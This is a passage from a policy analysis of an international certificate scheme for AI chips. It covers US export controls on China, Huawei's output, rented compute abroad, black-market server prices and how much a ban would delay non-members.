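Malaysia would still depend on the United States if it stayed out of a certificate scheme, because the best chips would still be American and Washington could still refuse to license them. Written rules that applied to every member would be better for Malaysia, but only if the United States gave up some of its licensing power. If a certified shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia still needed an American licence, Malaysia would have more paperwork without a more secure supply. Washington's most valuable offer would be to exempt certified trade between members from its own licences. It may not want to,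 since it can already set the terms alone.

The producers would lose sales. If China did not join, Nvidia could no longer apply to sell H200s there, and South Korean memory makers might also lose Chinese customers. The loss is small as long as factories can sell everything they make, because other buyers take the chips, but it would grow if demand fell. The members could share the cost, as the Montreal Protocol's members did through its fund, but the companies that lost the most would be among the richest in the world, and voters might object to compensating them.

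Belfield also acknowledges a complaint about fairness. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, a chip agreement could look like a club that makes rules for everyone else. He expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the agreement if they lose access to chips. Published tests and a vote for every member would help, although the countries that make chips would still have more influence than those that buy them.

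Finally, a member might comply faithfully while others cheat without consequence. The Kimberley Process decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia's objections kept the war in Ukraine off the agenda for three years in a row, according to the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. Western members also use this power. Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* lists Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK as the six that stopped a wider definition of conflict diamonds.

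Other agreements work without a veto. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds all parties. A chip scheme could use a similar vote to update the performance threshold. In 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, over Russia's opposition. Scher and colleagues would give control to a small executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. That would be quicker, but it would confirm smaller countries' suspicion that the two powers are in charge.

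The United States is unlikely to let other countries outvote it on which Nvidia chips may go where. It might accept automatic penalties, because everyone would know them in advance. For example, if a member failed to send receipts for more than 5 percent of its shipments in a year, the others would stop issuing certificates for exports to it until it caught up. The penalty wouldn't require a vote, so the member's allies couldn't veto it.

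## What could a non-member use instead of imported chips?

A government outside the scheme could have chips made domestically, or rent chips in a member country and use them over the internet. China does both, but its factories make far too few good chips to replace the ones it can't import, so renting would probably weaken an embargo more than domestic production would. Almost no other country could make its own chips.

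### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To add up chips of different speeds, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the speed of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Epoch AI's figures for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
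| Computing power produced, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chips compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Price | About $20,000 (assumed) | About $40,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80 percent of all Chinese AI computing output, so adding Cambricon, Alibaba and the other Chinese designers would bring the national total to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

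The gap in value for money is smaller. At these prices, a given amount of arithmetic costs about 3.4 times as much on Huawei's chip, but memory speed costs the same on both. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model generates answers, so Huawei's chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them.

Chinese makers reportedly held about 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025. That figure is easy to misread because American rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of that market. If Nvidia sold nothing in China, the Chinese makers' share would rise even if Chinese companies ended up with less computing power. The market share also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

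High-bandwidth memory is the biggest limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. About 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, and the rest will depend on the stockpile or on smuggling.

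Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. That is hardly more than it will make in 2026 with memory from all sources, and about 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory would cost more than $40 billion and still raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

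Chipmaking machines are the other constraint. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it has to print fine circuits in several passes on older ones, which is slower and costs more. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, SMIC may have trouble buying even the older machines.

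Satellite images provide separate evidence of the gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on the site's power capacity, inferred from its rooftop cooling units, and on the chips Huawei was selling when each building opened. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Of the other leading Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

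Huawei's chips at Horinger also seem to use two or three times as much electricity as Nvidia's 2022 H100s for the same work. The site's four AI buildings have about 286 megawatts of capacity for computers, but one was not yet running, which leaves perhaps 215 megawatts if the buildings are alike. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, that would power about 215,000 H100s, while Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000. This comparison is very rough, since nobody outside Huawei knows how full the buildings are.

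China can absorb some of that waste. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China's boom in power generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. That gap is proportionally far smaller than the gap in chips, which suggests that a lack of power and space is not what holds China back.

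Chinese companies have made progress in using Huawei's chips. In December 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it.

Training has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Since then Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, an embargo would make training more expensive for a Chinese company but wouldn't prevent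 it.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

A Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia has to make Huawei's chips work, and its engineers' complaints help Huawei fix its software. Epoch AI thinks this could become self-reinforcing, because better chips would lead to better models and more feedback, but says the process has barely begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes signs of it: Chinese chips are running popular models and starting to train new ones. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a commentary on the November restrictions, cites a *New York Times* report that Huawei is now central to China's AI effort, although President Trump tried to cripple the company in his first term.

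Chinese suppliers are investing heavily too. At the end of 2025, the memory maker CXMT was starting production of about 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month. In Epoch AI's model, it reaches 100,000 a month in 2028.

But Beijing might have paid for this anyway. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Beijing to keep up demand for Chinese chips through purchasing rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, whatever Washington does. American chips would then add to China's computing power without displacing Huawei's. China's reported reluctance to import H200s supports this.

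The Council on Foreign Relations also wants the controls to stay. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figures. The council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. This conflicts with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that Huawei would match Nvidia's 2026 output with a 26-fold increase.

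Much of the disagreement comes from treating all controls as one policy. A ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling memory and chipmaking machines limits what Huawei can make for them. For now the shortage of supplies matters more. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei already can't meet demand at home, so extra customers can't increase its output much this year. Their money could still pay for factories that open around 2030. The long-run effect remains a guess because we can't observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls.

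Epoch AI calculates that even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei might make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

If members embargoed only finished chips, Chinese makers would gain the customers and keep their supplies. Members would also need to restrict high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, and update the list of machines as methods changed. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits. It is starting with phone chips in 2026, and the first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030. Export controls cover few of the machines that bond these layers. Besi, a leading maker of them, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

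### Countries without a chip industry

A country such as Kazakhstan could not build a substitute soon enough to be useful. It would need chipmaking machines from member countries, engineers who have run an advanced factory, and high-bandwidth memory from one of three companies, all in member countries. China has needed years of state support to reach 4 percent of Nvidia's output, so a much smaller economy has no reason to try.

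A non-member could ask Huawei for chips, but Shilov's report suggests that Huawei has few to spare. Even if Huawei exported everything it made, Nvidia would account for about 96 percent of the two companies' combined output in 2026. By the simple formula for joining, a country facing that supply should join unless compliance would cost more than 92 percent of what it gains from having chips. China might still favour a few friendly governments for political reasons, and a few thousand chips, a small number for China, would be a large part of a small country's supply.

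A non-member country could use chips abroad, which would be easier than smuggling them in. It could pay for an AI service that runs in a member country, as most people and companies already do, or rent chips there and run its own software on them.

### Renting chips abroad

When a company rents chips in another country, only data crosses the border. The chips stay at the location listed on their certificate, so location checks and inspections can't reveal that the customer is barred.

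For years, American export law also didn't restrict renting chips remotely. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips that China couldn't and rent them to Chinese customers. TechSpot reports that a data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese companies that wanted to use the newest chips legally.

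In December 2025 Tencent, a Chinese internet company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A B200 has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the contract gave Tencent nearly half as much computing power as the Horinger site. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained models in South-East Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of that region's new capacity for five to seven years.

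Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and notes that providers don't seem to share their figures with the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all of China's computing power, including Western cloud services, at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that is about right, the top of the rental range is far too high. Even the bottom would be about a quarter of China's total. Smugglers may have supplied a similar amount, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error.

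In August 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By early November, Chinese companies expected new limits and were trying to secure capacity abroad before any were imposed, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026).

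### What the November rule forbids

The limits came a week later, in the same rule that extended licensing to five more countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s.

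Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count as one if they share work over a network. The rule also covers data centres that start serving Chinese companies after receiving their chips, and their operators may need a licence. Those that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop serving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people.

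A customer below the threshold can still do a lot of computing. In three months, 760 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Training one large model across those sites would be awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but the arrangement would work well for answering users, whose requests can be processed separately. Chinese companies may move training home and keep running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

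The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company could presumably rent chips that an American cloud company had installed in Virginia, unless some other sanction applied to the Chinese company.

### Rentals in a membership scheme

A membership scheme could cover rentals by making compliance with rental rules a condition of holding certified chips. In the illustrative version here, any operator that rented out more than a set amount of computing power would report the customer, its ultimate owner, the number of chips and the dates to its own government, which would add the rental to the chips' registry entries. Operators could not rent more than that amount to companies headquartered in non-member countries.

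Members would need to combine their records to catch a customer that splits its orders. Suppose a non-member's company rents 600 H200s in each of five data centres, two in Malaysia, two in Thailand and one in Japan. Each contract is below 12 million, but together they come to 47 million. No single operator or government would know the total. Members could find it by adding up their totals for each ultimate owner, without having to exchange the contracts.

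It is not obvious who should file the record, because one company may own a data centre, another the chips, and others may handle security or use the computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised this in guidance on the Diffusion Rule and told the owner of the chips to apply for approval. A scheme could likewise require the owner to file the record and to collect details from every company that resold access. Otherwise a chain of three or four resellers could hide a barred customer as effectively as distributors hide a barred buyer of chips.

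Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that under the Diffusion Rule, countries in the middle tier could get around their caps by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. A chip scheme could likewise license a few trusted operators to serve non-members. One advantage is that an operator can end a rental in minutes, whereas nobody can recall a server that has already reached a non-member. But non-members would have less reason to join if they could rent more computing power.

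Cloud companies would lose business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, about ten times the size of Tencent's contract. The eventual loss should be smaller, because some of those deals may get licences and other customers want the same chips. Operators that built data centres in Malaysia for Chinese tenants may find it harder to replace those customers.

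Customers would lose some privacy. A list of who rents how many chips would reveal which companies were about to train a large model, and a government might pass that information to a company it favours. With a high threshold, the scheme would not need to record nearly all other customers, including students and ordinary businesses. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, a customer with 760 chips spends about $13 million a year.

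Exemptions based on a customer's purpose are more intrusive than rules based only on who the customer is and how much computing power it rents. To know that a customer is running a recommender system and not training a chatbot, an operator has to inspect the work or take the customer's word. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs at least some identity checks, because without them it can't tell how companies get around its existing rules.

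### Downloaded models and more efficient methods

A non-member can also reduce the number of chips it needs by downloading a trained model instead of training its own. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are strong recent examples from China. A government that downloads one needs chips only to run it. A few servers may be enough for a ministry, but a service for millions of people would take thousands of chips.

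A chip scheme could do little to stop non-members from using published model weights, because people can copy the files without limit. The Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on some unpublished weights, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed that category. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Parekh lists distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips as the three American sources that had kept Chinese companies close behind, and writes that American AI companies are now trying to block distillation too.

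Engineers also find ways to get more work from each chip. SemiAnalysis gives two examples from Chinese companies: processing many users' requests together, so that the chip reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole group, and using one set of chips to process users' questions and another to generate the answers. Huawei designed the slower-memory version of the Ascend 950 for processing questions, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does.

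Suppose better methods halve the number of chips needed for a given task each year. A country with a tenth of the chips it needs for a task today would then have enough in a little over three years. That is valuable if it wants a good translation system or a tool for reading medical scans, since neither has to be better than anyone else's. It helps much less in a race, because members can use most of the same methods on many more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but that the United States could put its models to far more use because it would still own far more chips.

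## How much would the ban raise a non-member's costs?

US export controls already shut China out of the best AI chips, so black-market prices there are the closest evidence of how much a membership embargo would raise an outsider's costs. In late 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about a sixth more in China than in the United States. A year later, sellers were asking five or six times the American price. The increase was probably due more to smugglers having few servers left to sell than to the risks they took. That shortage slows a country down more than the higher price does.

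### Black-market prices in China

Journalists can find these prices because the trade is fairly open. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) explains that people in China may legally buy and sell restricted Nvidia chips if the import duties have been paid. The suppliers who send them are breaking American law. Dealers advertise on social media, and some let buyers test a server before buying.

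In 2024 the controls didn't seem to make computing more expensive in China. Renting a server with eight Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model, cost about $6 an hour there and $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* attributes the discount to abundant smuggled chips.

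In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Within weeks, Chinese dealers were selling large numbers of B200 servers for more than 4 million yuan each. In July the US government said it would allow H20 sales again, and several dealers told Wu and Olcott that black-market sales had dropped noticeably. By then the price of a B200 server had fallen to between 3 million and 3.5 million yuan. Growing supply may have contributed to the fall, and one dealer said there was "no shortage".

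By April 2026 China was short of Nvidia servers. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, cite four anonymous industry sources who linked the shortage to the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder the month before. Taiwan and Malaysia then began their own investigations. Chinese customs officers also blocked the H200s that Washington had approved, and Tom's Hardware reports that black-market H200 servers were selling for 50 percent more than their official price in China. The price of an older A100 server rose from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 in about six months.

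Legal shipments of Nvidia chips to China resumed on a small scale in September (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*), but they don't seem to have relieved the shortage. By 9 November a B300 server cost $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). BIS announced its limits on remote access a week later, so the new rule can't have caused most of the price increase. However, Nvidia had already told its overseas cloud partners to limit their Chinese business, and buyers may have expected the rule.

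Later in November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million. A Taiwanese news report from early December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), put the price at $3 million.

| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Price in the United States | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 | Over 4 million yuan | About $300,000 | About 85% |
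| July 2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | About $300,000 | About 50% |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 4 million yuan | About $500,000 | About 17% |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 million yuan | About $550,000 | About 86% |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan | $400,000 to $550,000 | 110% to 190% |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | $550,000 | About 410% |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth or sixth of that | 400% to 500% |
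| 3 December 2026 | B300 | $3 million | $550,000 | About 445% |

Some of these mark-ups are rough. The $300,000 for a B200 server comes from Wu and Olcott's estimate that the July price was about 50 percent above the American one. The rows for 9 November and 3 December use the American price from April. The B300 rows use April's exchange rate of 6.83 yuan to the dollar.

Most of the prices are sellers' asking prices or traders' recollections. Tom's Hardware puts the American price of a B300 system at nearly $400,000, but two of the sources for Pan and colleagues said $550,000, which would lower June's mark-up from 190 percent to 110 percent. The systems being compared may also have different configurations. Chinese prices may include import duties, which a legal buyer would also pay. CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for controlled chips in China but called the sellers' stock figures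 patchy and probably unreliable.

Mark-ups vary a lot between deals, even within the same market. In cases that Epoch AI collected from 2024 and 2025, one broker's customers paid about $103 million for chips originally priced at about $50 million. Another broker's customers paid $230 million for chips worth $180 million, a mark-up of 28 percent.

Rents are probably a better guide than server prices to what most Chinese companies pay for computing. In April a one-year lease on a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.80 an hour for each chip. By June, Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. 方 reports that B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 percent in the weeks after the November rule, while those in the United States fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

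An increase of 10 percent is hard to reconcile with servers at five times the American price. At April's rent, a $3 million server would take nine years to earn back its price. Even if rents have doubled since, it would take four and a half years, and by then the chips would be badly out of date. So few people are likely to be paying $3 million. According to 方, dealers in Shenzhen had run out of B300s and were offering older models, which suggests that some of these prices were for servers nobody could deliver.

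### What a smuggler has to charge

In the long run, the mark-up has to cover the smuggler's costs. Suppose a smuggler buys a chip at the legal price, which we can call 1, and spends c on shipping, shell companies and bribes. There is a chance q that the authorities seize the chip before delivery, in which case the smuggler also pays a penalty F. Both c and F are multiples of the legal price. If the chip gets through, the buyer pays 1 + m. The smuggler breaks even when

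(1 − q)(1 + m) = 1 + c + qF, or m = (c + q(1 + F)) / (1 − q).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose handling costs a tenth of the legal price (c = 0.1) and the penalty equals the legal price (F = 1). If the authorities seize 10 percent of chips, the smuggler needs a 33 percent mark-up to break even. If they seize 30 percent, the smuggler needs a 100 percent mark-up. The mark-up rises faster than the risk of seizure because the smuggler has to recover the losses on more seized chips from fewer sales.

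Real values would be hard to obtain. Invoices and commissions in court records could give c. Estimating q would require knowing how many shipments smugglers attempted as well as how many the authorities seized. F would come from fines and confiscations, plus some allowance for the risk of prison. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a deal, but a broker in China may never pay one. If F is zero, a 30 percent chance of seizure requires a mark-up of only 57 percent.

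The nearest published figure to q is Epoch AI's guess at the share of diverted computing power that investigators or journalists eventually discover, which has a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. But many of those discoveries come after the chips have reached China and the smuggler has been paid. If p is the chance of a penalty at any time, the break-even mark-up becomes (c + q + pF) / (1 − q). With a 5 percent chance of seizure (q) and a 25 percent chance of a penalty (p), the break-even mark-up is 42 percent. That is close to the mark-up on B200s in July 2025, but most of the inputs are invented, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

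The first formula can also be solved for the seizure rate that would justify a given mark-up. With the same invented costs, the 17 percent mark-up of late 2025 implies that smugglers were losing about 3 percent of their chips, and a mark-up of 400 percent implies that they were losing 65 percent. There is no evidence that the authorities seize such a large share of smuggled chips, so anyone who actually sold servers at November's prices probably made a very large profit.

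More checks under a certificate scheme don't always raise the price of smuggled chips. When smugglers compete and can easily get more chips, a higher risk of seizure raises what they charge. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs. But when chips are very scarce, their price depends on what buyers will pay. Extra costs then mostly reduce smugglers' profits, unless the costs are high enough to make some smugglers quit.

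At a mark-up of 400 percent, a smuggler could lose half the chips and still make a large profit. Such profits would attract new smugglers, so enforcement would have to keep improving for the ban to succeed.

### The cost of computing

A mark-up on chips raises the cost of computing by a smaller percentage, because chips are only part of that cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Smugglers usually sell whole servers, so the mark-up applies to that 60 percent. A mark-up of 33 percent then adds 20 percent to the cost of computing, and a mark-up of 100 percent adds 60 percent. If a non-member really paid 400 percent extra for every server, its computing would cost 3.4 times as much.

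The 60 percent comes from Epoch AI's model of a data centre that a large American cloud company owns and runs. The share would be higher in a country with cheap electricity and construction, so a mark-up would raise total costs by a larger percentage there. As a rough check, Epoch AI has also estimated that hardware makes up $30 billion, or 68 percent, of the $44 billion needed to build a gigawatt of AI capacity. That estimate leaves out electricity and other running costs.

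Substitutes limit the price increase, since nobody should pay more for a smuggled Nvidia chip than for the next best option. At list prices, a given amount of arithmetic costs about 3.4 times as much on Huawei's Ascend 950DT as on a B300, so a company that trains models should switch to Huawei once the mark-up on B300s passes roughly 240 percent. The real switching point is probably higher because Huawei's chips use more electricity and its software is harder to work with. For generating answers, which depends more on memory speed, companies might switch at a mark-up close to zero.

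November's asking prices were far above 240 percent, probably because Huawei was short of chips too, and a substitute holds prices down only if buyers can get it. Chinese chips have long had this problem. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B was a third as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and cost a third as much, but that Chinese chips have been available only in smaller quantities.

The November rule still lets small customers rent modest amounts of computing power abroad, so they have little reason to pay much more than the foreign rent. This may be why rents in China have risen much less than server prices.

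### From cost to delay

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a ban makes a task k times as expensive, better algorithms would bring it back to the old cost after ln k / ln 6 years at that rate. The same formula applies to a shortage, where a country with a quarter of the chips it needs has to wait until the task takes a quarter of the computing power.

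| Effect of the ban | If algorithms improve 2-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs 20% more | 3.2 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| Computing costs 60% more | 8.1 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| A quarter of the chips | 24 months | 9.3 months | 7.2 months |

The range from 2 to 10 is realistic. One of Ho and colleagues' estimates, based on a family of Meta models, is a fivefold improvement, with a confidence interval from 2 to 10. Another estimate has an interval that starts at 1, which would mean no improvement.

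Limits on quantity cause longer delays than these price increases and are harder to escape. A government that doesn't want to wait three months can pay 60 percent more and get all the computing it planned. But if smugglers can supply only a quarter of the chips it wants, more money won't help much once it has bought that quarter. The amount of AI work the country can do depends on how many chips arrive, and the black-market price mainly determines which companies get them.

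The delay may also last much longer than the table suggests, because members' algorithms improve too. Suppose a member trains a new model in January and a non-member with a quarter as many chips matches it in October. By then, the member can train a stronger model using methods developed since January. The non-member stays about nine months behind for as long as it has a quarter as many chips, and falls further behind if the members' stock grows faster than its own. This lag matters most to a government trying to keep up with a rival's cyber-weapons.

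A country with few chips may also benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods raised efficiency about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade for models trained with the amounts of computing common in 2023, but possibly as little as 20-fold for tiny models. No government would train models that small, but if the same pattern holds at larger sizes, the sixfold estimate is too favorable to a non-member. Researchers also need chips to test new ideas, so a shortage could slow the discovery of better methods.

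### Three kinds of non-member

China is the obvious example of a large state with its own chip industry. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If a certificate scheme had stopped all of that smuggling, it would have set China back about 2.7 months, assuming computing power grows sixfold a year. Stopping half of it would have set China back 1.2 months. Stopping all smuggling and also ending China's rentals abroad might have removed about half of its computing power, a delay of four to five months, using the lowest estimate of how much it rents.

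A complete ban looks much more powerful when compared with free trade. Before the 2022 controls, China provided a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2024). A quarter of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 1.1 million from Chinese makers. With only its own chips, China would add about a sixth of the computing power it could otherwise have added that year, equivalent to a delay of about 12 months.

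So existing controls probably already cause much of the delay that a ban could, and a certificate scheme would add a few months by closing the gaps. Even a few months may be too high an estimate for a scheme that started now, because the shortage of late 2026 suggests that smugglers are already bringing in fewer chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, 方 reports, citing Reuters, though Huawei has few chips to spare.

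A rich state without a chip industry would be in a weaker position. Suppose a Gulf monarchy stays outside the scheme and wants 100,000 B300s for a national data centre. At American prices, the 12,500 servers would cost about $6.9 billion. A 100 percent mark-up would raise that to about $13.8 billion, which the government might be willing to pay. But 100,000 chips is more than a third of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in 2025. The monarchy would have to bid against Chinese buyers for them, and satellites could easily spot a data centre that large.

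A non-member that got 5,000 chips would have a twentieth of what it wanted, which would delay it by about 20 months. It would have no way to expand and no maintenance from Nvidia, which refuses to support smuggled systems. Joining would almost certainly be better, unless the government strongly objected to inspections.

The ban might raise a small buyer's costs very little. A ministry that wants 64 B300s to run a published model would need eight servers, which cost about $4.4 million in the United States and $24 million at December's black-market price. But it could instead rent 64 chips in a member country for about $4 million a year, and a rental that small would fall well below any sensible reporting threshold. If sanctions prevented that, it could look for older chips in China, where an A100 server costs less than $90,000. One vendor in Shenzhen says he already sells Nvidia chips to Russians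 and Iranians, according to Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026).

Eight missing servers are also very hard to find. The ban would therefore do little against a small government or criminal group that needed only a few dozen chips.

### What members would pay

The largest cost to members is probably lost sales. In early 2025, Nvidia reported that 13 percent of its revenue came from customers with billing addresses in China, down from 17 percent a year earlier, and analysts thought it had shipped $12 billion worth of H20s there in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Jensen Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia if it could offer competitive products (Potkin, Mo and Goh, *China Nvidia GPU Demand Hot Despite Beijing Suppression*). He was arguing for permission to sell there, so that figure may be optimistic.

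Nvidia has already lost most of its data-centre sales in China. In 2025 it warned investors that it might be "effectively foreclosed" from that market, Fortune (2025) reported. A scheme that excluded China would cost Nvidia more only if Washington would otherwise have relaxed its rules. Other customers are also waiting for chips. The day after BIS announced the November rule, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said she expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply.

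Data-centre operators in South-East Asia are more exposed. After the November rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, according to Stan. Operators in Asia tried to rent their spare capacity to Americans instead. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four countries in the region. The operators lost the tenants they had built for, and American customers got lower rents. A membership scheme would probably divide its costs and benefits just as unevenly, which is a good reason for richer members to pay for the inspectors.

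Slow paperwork could easily cost more than the inspections. An eight-chip server rented out at $7.19 an hour per chip brings in about $41,000 a month, or 7.5 percent of its American price. If waiting for certificates delayed a million chips a year by a month each, their owners would lose about $5 billion a year in rent, less whatever they saved on electricity. Grunewald's proposed audits of a million chips would cost $2.5 million. Members should therefore care much more about how quickly an office issues certificates than about how many people it employs.

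Government budgets are small by comparison. The whole budget that BIS has requested for 2027 would buy only about 800 B300 servers.

### Have controls already slowed China?

McGuire wants tighter controls and approves of the November rule. His argument depends on the number of chips China gets, and 2026 prices support him on that point. Companies would be unlikely to pay three times as much for an A100 server, whose chips Nvidia launched in 2020, if they could get enough new chips. Semafor treats the demand for B300s as a sign that the restrictions have hurt China's technology industry.

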